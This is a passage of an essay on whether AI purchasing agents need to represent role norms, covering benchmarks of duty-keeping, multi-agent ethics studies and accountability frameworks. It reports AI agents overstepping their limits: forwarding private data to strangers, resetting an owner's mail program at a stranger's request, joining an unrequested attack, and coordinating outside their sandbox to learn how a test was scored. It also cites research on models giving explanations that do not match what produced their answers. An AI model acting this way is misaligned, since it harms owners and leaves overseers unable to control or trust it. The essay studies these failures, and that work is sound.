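Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. The top two rows fit this conclusion. Changing the regime moves Claude's failure rate from 10% to 80%, while switching between the two models under the federal regime changes the rate by only five points. But under the socialist regime, the rate ranges from 10% to 100% across all six models. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the structure. This explanation is hard to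 believe for qwen3.5-4b, a small model that did far worse than the more capable Claude.

Each figure rests on only 8 to 12 runs. For one failure in ten runs, an exact 95% confidence interval extends from under 1% to about 45%. The regimes also differ in several respects, so the results cannot show which feature helped. The high failure rates under the federal regime are hard to reconcile with distributed oversight, the explanation that Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru favour. The judging model is a smaller concern because, in a sample of 200 segments, it flagged about three quarters of the cases that human annotators flagged, and 82% of its flags matched theirs.

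The agents learned the structure by reading descriptions of their roles, authority and constraints. The program that ran the simulation mostly passed on messages and worked out the results of the agents' actions, so the regimes worked largely through what the agents had read. This matters for the third premise because it is evidence for designing roles carefully but gives little support to the idea that agents can do without norms. Written norms did not make the agents safe, however. Lightweight safeguards reduced the risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures.

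### What is hard to control from outside

In arguing for leaving choices to agents, Derakhshan and colleagues emphasise that norms can conflict. A defender of outside controls can reply that the institution should resolve the conflicts itself. García-Camino and colleagues give alternative rules for an act that is both obligatory and prohibited: the institution can ignore the attempt, allow it, or record an exception to handle separately. This works when somebody foresaw the conflict or can deal with it in time. It would not have helped with the €4,000 part, because the finance officer was away and a fixed ranking would have treated the possible loss of a month's samples like any other delay.

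For standards that need interpretation, the defender can give the judgement to a separate reviewer. That may well be better than relying on the buyer, which has a reason to be lenient when it is in a hurry. But a buyer that cannot tell a serious quote from a token one will keep submitting bad quotes for the reviewer to send back. If a freezer is due on Friday, there may be no time for the four or so rounds that Waites's system typically needed.

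Designers can prepare for unforeseen cases by forbidding everything they have not explicitly allowed, which García-Camino and colleagues consider less risky than allowing anything not forbidden. The agent then stops when it meets something new, and a university may prefer that to a wrong order. The method fails when a new fact makes an approved action wrong. For example, the cheapest supplier might ask for payment in advance and then mention in an email that it has become insolvent. The governor would still let the order through, because the price is within the limit, there are three quotes and the supplier is on the approved list.

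Blocking forbidden actions also cannot make an agent do its duty. Derakhshan and colleagues observe that a designer can disable a forbidden action, but an agent with only one action available may still not perform it. A contributor to an online discussion, *What are the challenges and problems with programming law*, makes the related point that the surest way for an AI system never to break the law is to do nothing. A defender of outside controls can answer with deadlines and penalties, or have the institution perform the duty itself. For instance, the payment system could automatically file a waiver whenever an order goes out on two quotes. But these measures all require the institution to know that a duty has arisen. If only the buyer has read the email about the husband's firm, the institution won't know to start a deadline.

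The university could have a second agent read everything the buyer reads. That agent could report the conflict of interest, but only if it represented the norm. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the buyer in particular must represent every norm of its role, but some role-holder with access to the relevant facts must still do so. Choosing the buyer usually takes the least extra work because it has to read the email anyway. Adding a second reader would also mean sharing confidential prices more widely.

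### Agents that refuse illegal orders

An outside control may belong to the person it needs to restrain. Suppose the department head tells the purchasing agent to invent two quotes. The governor will count three quotes and release the order. If she also controls the governor, she can switch the check off.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that designers should make AI agents obey human laws, because increasingly capable agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. They say an agent should refuse illegal actions even when its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that an agent obeys the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving it power.

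A defender of outside controls would sensibly give them to someone other than the principal, such as an independent auditor. An auditor who phoned the suppliers would discover the invented quotes, but that might happen months after the university had paid, whereas the agent could refuse at once.

One difficulty is that present law imposes duties on persons, so an AI system has no legal duties to follow, as O'Keefe (2025) acknowledges in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. The proposed solution is to let agents bear legal duties without becoming legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this idea with existing legal forms, including one from Spain. The difficulty is smaller for a university's own rules, since the university can address them to whoever or whatever fills the role.

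Others doubt that law-following adds anything. In the discussion of an earlier post on the idea, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, the post's author explained that the proposal covers only a defined set of laws. A critic accepted that this removes some of the problems, but argued that an AI system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That depends on whose preferences the system follows, since the head of the department prefers the invented quotes.

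Hernandez Delgado also examines the technical constraints on aligning agents with the law. The simulations that Pierucci and colleagues cite give reason to doubt that representing a norm is enough to make an agent follow it, because a model can acknowledge a policy while breaking it. This is a reason to keep outside controls alongside the agent's own norms. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account only a first step.

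### How much of the premise survives

The need for norms inside the purchasing agent varies with the type of norm:

| Type of norm | What outside controls can do | What the buyer must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an amount (€5,000) | Refuse any larger order | Nothing, though knowing the limit avoids wasted attempts |
| Ban on an act that software can recognise (approving its own order) | Require a second account | Nothing, if the approver is independent |
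| Duty with a countable result (three quotes, a waiver) | Count, set deadlines or act automatically | Enough to handle conflicts with other duties |
| Standard that needs judgement (a serious quote) | Send the quotes to a reviewer | The standard, unless the reviewer can do all the judging |
| Duty that depends on what the buyer learns (a conflict of interest) | Check registers, or have another agent read the same messages | The duty, unless the other agent represents it |
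| Limit on what the principal may order (no invented quotes) | Give checks to an independent auditor | The limit, if the breach has to be stopped in time |

A department could avoid the lower rows by giving its software a smaller role. The software would collect prices and fill in forms, and a member of staff would assess the quotes, read the correspondence and place the order. The software would then need almost no representation of norms, but the department would still have to pay someone to do most of the buyer's job.

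## Whether language-model agents keep the duties of their roles

A department that gives its agent the buyer's whole role must rely on the agent to apply some of the norms itself, such as the duty to report a conflict of interest that only the agent has noticed. The fourth premise is that the agent can do this, because norms can guide an agent that represents them. Several experiments from 2026 provide some evidence about how often norms do guide such agents. There is also an argument that norms cannot guide a language model at all, however well it behaves.

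### The argument from optimisation

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) applies this argument to models trained on people's ratings of their answers. Sarma first distinguishes rules that an engineer can program, such as "Do not output X", from norms such as "Do not assert anything without sufficient evidence", which apply in situations that nobody listed in advance. Sarma also holds that the capacity to respond to norms distinguishes agents from instruments. A witness and a recording played in court may both convey that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth.

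The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent must treat some limits as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can pay for crossing them.
2. It must stop when it is about to cross one, through a mechanism that stands outside its calculation of what is best.
3. Training compresses everything the raters care about into a single score, which gives every value a price in terms of the others.
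4. The trained system always goes on to the highest-scoring output, so nothing in it can call a halt.
5. It therefore meets neither condition, and neither more computing power nor better training will change that.

Sarma supports the second step with a regress argument. A monitor that reasons about whether the system is working properly relies on the same reasoning that may have failed, so it needs a monitor of its own, and so on. The alarm must therefore interrupt directly, as pain makes a person pull a hand off a stove. To illustrate the third step, Sarma supposes that accuracy contributes 100 points to the system's score. The system will then give up accuracy whenever doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. In Sarma's view, training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because a refusal is only the output that scored best, and a clever prompt can make compliance score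 higher.

The argument is weakest where it infers how a trained model works from how it was trained. Training adjusts a model so that its answers earn a high score, but the finished model does not normally use that score when it answers, and what it computes instead is an open question. Sarma accepts a similar distinction for people. Natural selection favoured fitness but produced brains that do not calculate it, which is part of Sarma's explanation of how people can respond to norms. By the same reasoning, training for a score could produce a model with some mechanism that treats certain limits as fixed. Current models may not have such a mechanism, but the argument hasn't ruled it out.

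Absolute limits also suit only some of a role's duties, plausibly including "Do not invent quotes". They don't suit the three-quote rule, because an agent that always stopped rather than break it would have missed the delivery date for the €4,000 part.

### What a behavioural test can settle

The fourth premise requires only that a norm affect the agent's choices, which is less than Sarma demands. An experimenter can test for this effect by changing the facts that matter to a duty and checking whether the agent's conduct changes as the duty requires. Alternatively, she can keep the facts the same, state the duty to some agents but not others, and compare how the two groups act.

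Sarma would not accept a good result as evidence of norm-responsiveness, on the view that outside observation can show that an agent lacks this capacity but never that it has it. The evidence that models lack it consists of familiar failures, such as the one in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and had assured them were real. But people also flatter clients and make up references, and Sarma treats a person who does this as having the capacity and failing to use it. The same failure in a model therefore cannot by itself show that the model lacks the capacity, and only the argument about training could show that.

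A behavioural test does not establish why an agent follows a rule. The purchasing agent might get a third quote because it treats the rule as binding, or because its training makes that likely in such cases. The university can ignore the difference as long as both reasons lead to the same orders. They may lead to different orders when somebody pressures the agent in a way no tester thought of, so a good result is evidence mainly about situations like those in the test.

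### Weighing reviews

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* makes both kinds of change. Its benchmark, RI-Bench, covers senior roles whose holders turn other people's material into a decision, a ruling or a report. The agents could list, search and read the files of a real case. In the median run they opened every file, so most failures did not come from leaving files unopened. Some prompts listed the agent's duties as well as its title and task. For example, a program chair was told to override a recommendation that merely counts votes.

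The first duty is to weigh arguments. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair reads a paper's reviews and makes a recommendation, and a program chair decides. The experimenters took 118 real submissions and kept each paper and its authors' reply to reviewers, but replaced the reviews with generated ones. In the control version, three detailed reviews agreed with the conference's real decision and one generic review, made of stock phrases, disagreed. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews opposed the real decision and one detailed review supported it.

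When the prompt contained only the title and task, the program chair sided with the generic majority in 457 of 944 decisions, or 48%. Stating the duties in the prompt reduced this to 28%. The second chair added very little, agreeing with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of the 944 decisions, and in 891 of 939 even when told to decide independently. If a university uses an agent to approve its buyer's decisions, the agent could mostly repeat the buyer's conclusions.

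A chair that agrees with three generic reviews may have reached the same view by reading the paper, rather than by counting the reviewers' votes. The experimenters therefore had the models decide from the paper alone. The models disagreed with the conference's real decision in 31% of cases without reviews, compared with 48% with them, so 17 percentage points can be attributed to the reviews. This difference disappeared once the prompt stated the chair's duties.

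Removing every numerical score from the reviews reduced how often the agents followed the majority by only three points, so they were responding mostly to the arguments in the reviews. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs without the list of duties followed a two-to-one majority in 28% of decisions, a three-to-one majority in 53% and a four-to-one majority in 62%. With the duties, the figures were 24%, 27% and 37%. When two detailed reviews disagreed with two generic ones, the agents favoured the detailed side more than their own reading of the paper would predict. They can evidently tell a good argument from a stock one, but they give more weight to the size of the majority.

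Stating the duties also had the side effect of lowering the chairs' agreement with the majority in the control version, where the majority had written the detailed reviews. Agreement fell from 99% to 91%, and for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 97% to 83%. The instruction to think independently had made the chairs more willing to reject any majority, even one that had argued its case well. In the same way, a buyer told to be strict about token quotes might start turning away serious suppliers.

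The conference's real decisions are also an imperfect standard, because a committee can accept a weak paper or reject a strong one. In a small pilot, two annotators with a background in machine learning read four of the papers and checked the main points of the dissenting review and of one majority review. They rated more of the dissenter's points as accurate, but one annotator judged the majority side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other on three. If they were right, a chair that sided with those majorities was doing its job.

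A general tendency to reject papers could distort the figures too. Across both prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the generic majority on 72% of the papers the conference had accepted and only 15% of those it had rejected. For these reasons, 48% is not the rate at which chairs breached their duty. The shift between the two versions of the same case is better evidence. When the reviews changed, 621 decisions that had matched the conference's moved to the new majority's side, and five moved the other way.

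### Checking counsel and reporting witnesses

A judge has a duty to verify what counsel claim. For each of 120 US Supreme Court cases, the experimenters planted one false procedural fact in one side's argument, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the correct record in the file. The models acting as judges adopted the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. This duty is easier than weighing reviews because the record contains a definite answer. The models may also have remembered some of the cases from training, so the low rate doesn't prove that they checked the record.

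Stating the judge's duties hardly changed how often the error got through, but the share of rulings that named the error and rejected it rose from 9% to 25%. Most of the other rulings gave the correct fact without comment. Both kinds of ruling give the parties an accurate account of the procedure, but only the explicit correction tells them that counsel misstated it. Similarly, a buyer that sets aside a token quote and finds another without reporting it has followed the purchasing rule, but the finance office never learns which supplier sends token quotes.

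The third role is the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, who must relay what witnesses said and the limits they put on it. For each of 120 real inquiries, the experimenters chose a central claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote it to include two limitations, such as a small sample and a short period. Of the claims the reports cited, 47% appeared with neither limitation, compared with 33% when the prompt stated the chair's duties. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it told the finance office that a freezer cost €3,200 but left out that the price excluded delivery and expired on Friday.

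The chairs also cited more claims when they had the list of duties, so some of the improvement could have come from a different selection of claims. But among the 723 claims that chairs cited under both prompts, the loss fell from 46% to 33%, so by this scoring most of the improvement did not come from selection. The absolute level of loss is much less certain. A language model did the scoring, and when three people labelled a sample of the same reports, their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%. One annotator's labels showed no difference from stating the duties.

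### Differences between the eight models

The table gives the failure rate for each model, first with only the title and task and then with the duties stated.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Adopted the false fact | Dropped both limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% → 19% | 2% → 1% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% → 25% | 0% → 0% | 34% → 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% → 30% | 1% → 0% | 44% → 26% |
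| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% → 36% | 3% → 0% | 45% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% → 33% | 5% → 6% | 57% → 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% → 23% | 7% → 7% | 65% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% → 27% | 4% → 4% | 60% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% → 29% | 2% → 3% | 48% → 29% |
| All eight | 48% → 28% | 3% → 3% | 47% → 33% |

Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the list of duties on reviews or witnesses, but its rates were already the lowest without the list. It also disagreed with the conference's decision in 20% of cases when it saw the paper alone, so the generic majority seems to have had no net effect on it. GLM-5.3 was at the other extreme, since its rate of 71% was 47 points higher than when it saw the papers alone. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved greatly at weighing reviews but did not improve at relaying limitations, which suggests that a model's response to one stated duty is a poor guide to its response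 to another.

General ability did not predict the results well either. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index, but last in average score on the three duties when given only its title and task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked sixth on the index and third on the duties. Eight models are too few to establish that capability and keeping duties are unrelated, but a university could not safely choose a model as its buyer by capability ranking.

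The software that runs a model and gives it tools may also matter. On a set of hard cases, stating the duties raised DeepSeek's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.26 in one such program but by only 0.02 in another. A department may therefore learn little about its own agent from published results for the underlying model.

These results give the fourth premise qualified support. Of the 456 decisions that went with the generic majority under the plain prompt and have a valid counterpart, 222 changed when the prompt stated the duties and 234 did not. Some of the unchanged decisions may reflect an honest view of the paper. Telling an agent its duties has a clear effect, but a designer cannot assume that it is sufficient.

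### Duties that fall between agents

The agents in RI-Bench worked from fixed material and never talked to the people or agents who supplied it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an "AI organisation" on the same tasks. An AI organisation is a group of agents that run on the same model and talk to each other, with different roles and a common goal.

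Ten of the twelve tasks were requests to a consultancy. The experimenters based them on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. A language model scored each proposal for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The remaining two tasks went to a software team. One was to recommend news articles that attract many views, and false stories attracted the most. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

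With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisation achieved more for the business than the single agent did and scored lower on ethics in all three settings. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, with every score scaled from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
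| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests than the organisations did, and a refusal counted as fully ethical. These extra refusals accounted for about 22% of the gap in consultancy ethics scores. The rest of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that answered the request. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, gave the organisations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

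The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split each task into parts, and the agents tended to drop any constraint that nobody had written into a part. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents responsible for financial projections or web searches did their part of the task without raising any. When an agent did object, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved the strategy even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

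Each of these agents might have done what its role description required, but none of the descriptions included the duty. The purchasing department could have the same problem if it divided the buyer's job among one agent that reads suppliers' emails, one that compares prices and one that places orders. The first agent would read the remark about the married bidder, but if only the third had the rule about conflicts of interest, no agent would report it.

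The effect depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap nearly closed in two settings and stayed the same in the third. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, in one case because the single agent's proposals were already poor on ethics. Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy's structure across 90 organisations and found that this made little difference to the gap, whereas the simulated governments of Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru behaved very differently under different regimes. The ethics scores measured general standards of conduct rather than the specific duties of a consultant or programmer, so they bear on the fourth premise indirectly. They show that a role which focuses an agent on its own task can weaken norms that the same model applies when it works alone.

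### Better work without assigned roles

If roles narrow what agents attend to, a designer might consider dropping them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) recommends something close to this, based on more than 20,000 runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the best-performing arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the earlier agents' finished work, chose its own role and could decline to contribute. In the comparison arrangement, a coordinator assigned the roles and the other agents worked in parallel.

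With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, quality scored 0.875 when the agents chose their own roles and 0.767 when roles were assigned, a difference of 14%. Two other models showed a gain of about 12%. But the agents that chose their roles could also build on completed work, so the choice of roles may not explain the gain. A more direct comparison tested eight agents with free roles against eight with fixed ones. Free roles raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.5% and lowered that of GLM-5, a weaker model, by 9.6%. In an early test, agents did worst when they all chose simultaneously without seeing each other's work.

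A language model produced these scores by judging whether each solution was accurate, complete, coherent and ready to use, not whether the agents had kept their duties. An order based on two quotes that delivers the freezer by Friday could earn full marks on all four criteria and score higher than an order based on three quotes that delivers on Monday. Dochkina also calculates an overall index in which risk, including failures of compliance, has a weight of 15%, while speed and cost have 20% each, so a group can make up for breaking rules by working faster. Sarma thinks optimised systems trade norms away in just this manner, and Dochkina's index builds that trade into the evaluation.

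This research also uses the word "role" differently, to mean a specialism, such as analyst or architect, that an agent takes up for one task. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments. Such roles may work well for writing a migration plan, but a finance officer who wants to know who should have reported the married bidder needs a position that existed before the order and still exists after it. An agent that may withdraw whenever it expects to add little could also leave nobody to perform a duty. The finding supports letting agents divide the work within a role as they see fit, but not leaving the role's duties unassigned.

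### Lacking, misreading or disregarding a norm

An agent that orders a freezer on two quotes may not have known the three-quote rule. It may have known the rule but misread it, for instance by counting quotes from two firms with the same owner as separate quotes. Or it may have known that the rule applied and ordered anyway. The department can tell the first agent the rule and explain to the second what counts as a quote, but it probably needs an outside control for the third.

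Live agents have shown signs of the first two problems. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner, and the researchers tried to make it act for somebody else. The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers. One stranger claimed to be short of time and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

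The owners do not seem to have told the agents in any detail whom they could obey, so the agents may have lacked a norm here. Another case looks more like a misreading of a norm. An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when he asked for the whole email, it forwarded it with the number, bank details and medical information included. The agent seems to have had a norm against disclosing such data, but failed to see that it applied when the request did not name the data.

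One agent also misjudged who had the power to authorise its actions. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox, and the owner had to set the program up again. The agent had kept a confidence, as a good assistant might, but it had let a stranger authorise damage to its owner's system. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures occur, and they give no rates. They also describe agents that resisted, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email.

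Three events later in 2026 involved agents that exceeded the scope of an authorised task. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This aim is equally consistent with the agents having no norm about where the test ended and with their having one but giving more weight to the score.

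The UK AI Security Institute then tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase could reflect greater skill at completing attacks, less regard for the limits of the task, or both. We cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the model misread those limits or understood and ignored them.

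Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such unreliability is hard to diagnose, because an agent that sometimes stays in scope may do so by luck, because it understands only some wordings of the limit, or because it obeys only when little is at stake. A tester could begin to distinguish these explanations by running the same task with the limit omitted, stated and reworded, and then by raising what the agent stands to gain from crossing it. If an agent restates the limit correctly, notes that it applies and still crosses it, better wording alone probably won't keep it in scope.

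## Who answers for what an agent does in a role

When an agent restates a limit and then crosses it, somebody has to explain what happened, and it may not be the agent. The fifth premise is that institutions can oversee conduct and require an account of it only if people can trace acts to the norms of a role. The finance officer needs the three-quote rule to judge an order placed on two quotes, but it is less clear that the agent that placed the order must have the rule too for her to judge it.

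### What giving an account involves

In an accountability relation, the account-giver must explain itself, and the account-taker may demand that explanation. The word "accountability" has other uses too, and Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. They still find a common core in the research, and they adopt three phases of accountability from Thomas Schillemans, a scholar of public administration.

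Suppose the finance officer notices that the department bought a €3,200 freezer after getting only two quotes. In the information phase, she receives the order, the quotes and the dates. In the debating phase, she asks why nobody waited for the third supplier, hears that the laboratory needed the freezer by Friday, and asks whether anyone checked if Monday would do. In the judgement phase, she decides whether the reason was good enough and what should follow. She might impose a penalty, have the error corrected, order compensation or change the procedure so that the problem does not recur.

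Responsibility is different from accountability. It can mean having a task to do in the future or having brought something about in the past. Cranefield and Oren repeat Melvin Dubnick's example of two people who meet on a bus because a passenger did not take the empty seat between them, and who later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand that the passenger account for it.

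In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature treats accountability as interchangeable with liability and transparency. Liability means having to bear the legal consequences, usually by paying. The university can be liable for the freezer even if nobody explains the order. Transparency means that information is available. A university that published all its purchases would be transparent even if it ignored every question about them.

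These distinctions narrow the premise. An institution could make an agent's owner pay for all damage without tracing anything to the norms of a role, but that would establish only liability. To judge whether an order was justified, the finance officer needs a standard.

### Agents that take part in accountability

Most research on accountable AI treats the software as something for people to examine. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need to account for its own actions and to demand accounts from others. Before a task, such an agent would choose its plan on the assumption that somebody might question it. During the task, it would record the relevant facts, the options it considered and its reasons for choosing one. Afterwards, it would select the part of the record that answers the question, since few people could read all of it.

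They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake, after which robots and drones from several countries work under a human operator. A delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes a longer route and meets an unmapped obstacle. The supplies are hours late, and the wounded get worse. The operator asks why the robot did not take a direct route and then why it did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that it may request one only if its mission has a priority above 5 and its map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was two hours old.

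The robot had followed its rule, so the operator lowers the rule's limit to one hour. The operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance and fly more often. Several drones stop working a few days later, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The supervisor then requires consulting a technician in future.

In this example the robot can name the norm it acted on, which leads the operator directly to the fault. A record of the route alone would not have done that. However, an engineer who had the robots' rules and knew the age of the map could have found the same fault without asking the robot.

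Cranefield and Oren argue that norms and commitments are important but not sufficient for accountability. An agent that knew the three-quote rule might still keep no record of why it rejected a quote, or answer a simple question with 400 pages of logs. It would also need to conduct the debate and, as an account-taker, decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile. The paper proposes a research agenda and supports it with a scenario, not a working system. It makes the case that norms would help an agent account for its actions, but not that the agent itself has to give the account.

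Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, whose view Cranefield and Oren discuss, base accountability on what parties expect of each other. Accountability requirements describe "how principals ought to act in each other's eyes". A university and a supplier that agree on a delivery date are accountable to each other from then on, even if nothing goes wrong. On this view, accountability requires norms almost by definition, because parties that are not entitled to expect anything of each other have no grounds to demand an account. But their contract can contain these expectations without either party's software representing them.

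### Accountability agreements

Baldoni and colleagues, whose principles for joining an organisation came up earlier, write an accountability as a formula with four places:

A(x, y, r, u)

The account-giver x is accountable to the account-taker y for u when the condition r holds. For the purchasing agent, this could be:

A(purchasing agent, finance office, request above €1,000, three quotes obtained before the order)

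The formula for an accountability looks like a commitment, but it permits the finance office to ask the agent for an explanation and obliges the agent to provide one. If the agent breaks a commitment, the office may complain but cannot require an explanation. The agent's duty to obtain the quotes comes from its role, not from the accountability.

If the agent obtained three quotes, it gives the record of them as its account, and if it did not, it has to disclose what prevented it, such as a supplier's withdrawal. Designers can also list events serious enough to trigger a request for an account automatically, so that the finance office learns of the problem while it can still act.

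Baldoni and colleagues then check that every accountability has a matching responsibility, which the account-giver declares for itself. In the divided purchasing department described earlier, one agent reads suppliers' emails and another places the orders. If the ordering agent is accountable for reporting conflicts of interest but only the email-reading agent has taken on the task of looking for them, the check would show that the ordering agent's accountability has no matching responsibility.

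Cranefield and Oren summarise later work in which Baldoni and colleagues describe an accountability agreement as a special kind of norm. The agreement records the two parties, the task, the condition for requesting an account and one or more templates for the account. Agents can build an account of a whole process from accounts of its parts, so the ordering agent could ask the email reader for its part of the account before answering the finance office.

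The account in this design is a sequence of events. It could show that the third supplier withdrew at noon and that the agent placed the order at one o'clock, but not why the agent considered two quotes acceptable. Cranefield and Oren consider the design a sound basis for the information phase and want an open-ended debate to follow, because agents from different organisations may not share the same knowledge or norms.

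### Whether the institution's records would be enough

A purchasing system can record each order and its quotes without the agent's help. The finance officer can check that record against the three-quote rule and identify a breach. She can then trace the agent's act to the rule it broke, even though only she and the university's regulations represent that rule.

Records are less informative about omissions. A log may show that the agent opened an email in which the head of the laboratory mentioned her husband's firm, and that it never reported a conflict of interest. This establishes the breach but not the reason for it. Kibble recommends letting an agent explain itself before any sanction, because a strange act may come from deliberate deviance, loyalty to different norms or a misunderstanding. The finance officer would respond differently to each.

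A log can also omit important facts. If the agent rejects a quote as a token bid, the purchasing system may record only that the quote was rejected. An agent that represented the rule against token bids could use it to determine that the reason should be recorded too. The university could record everything instead of relying on the agent to choose, but somebody would then have to search the log for the relevant entry.

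Asking the agent for its reason may mislead the finance officer, because a language model's explanation may not match what produced its choice. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models example questions whose right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to a new question, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked questions with and without a hint and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the researchers presented the hint as information from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Newer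 models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to the agents a university would use now.

Other evidence is more favourable. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had difficulty concealing what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. An agent that plans a long evasion of the purchasing rules may therefore reveal more than one that makes a quick, biased choice between two quotes. Models also seem to have some access to their own internal states. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) cites an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's self-reports reflected it. Lindsey found that the ability to report such changes was limited and highly unreliable.

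An unfaithful reason can still help show whether an action was justified. If the agent says that only one firm makes the part, the finance officer can check the claim. If it is true and the rules exempt such purchases, the order was justified, whatever caused the agent to place it. But to predict what the agent will do next time, she needs to know the real cause.

For that, she would do better to rerun the case with one fact changed, as in the behavioural tests described earlier, than to ask about it. She could not do the same with a human buyer, who would remember the week from the first time. But the university would have to use the same versions of the model and its instructions, and Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers and deployers keep changing both.

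### Whether software can be the one that answers

Even an accurate report of the agent's reasons is only part of accountability, because somebody also has to bear the consequences. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, holds that regulations apply to people when agents merely represent them, as in most electronic commerce. It compares such an agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing for a business owner. The owner bears the consequences of a bad filing, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

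The exception is a problem for the view that only the owner can ever be held responsible. The accountant's professional role has its own duties, and the accountant faces personal consequences for breaking them. A software agent might have equally detailed duties, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine.

Fenoglio argues for the stricter view that only people are accountable for what a language model produces. On this view, someone can undertake a commitment only if they have a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction their conduct and withdraw their standing. Fenoglio holds that no behavioural test can show that a model has this position, because the position is not a capability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

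That conclusion is compatible with part of what Cranefield and Oren want. They consider learning one of the main purposes of accountability, alongside control. An agent that supplies records, answers questions and corrects its rules can serve that purpose even if sanctions don't hurt it. The finance officer could therefore get part of the account from the software and judge the department.

But assigning duties to software could give its owners an excuse. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. The proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors avoids legal personhood, but a department could still claim that it had instructed the agent properly and that the agent alone was at fault.

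The excuse works only if the agent's duty replaces the department's. Human institutions often impose both duties, as when an employer has to answer for an employee's negligence while the employee faces discipline. The university could likewise write the three-quote rule into the agent's role and require the department to answer for every breach.

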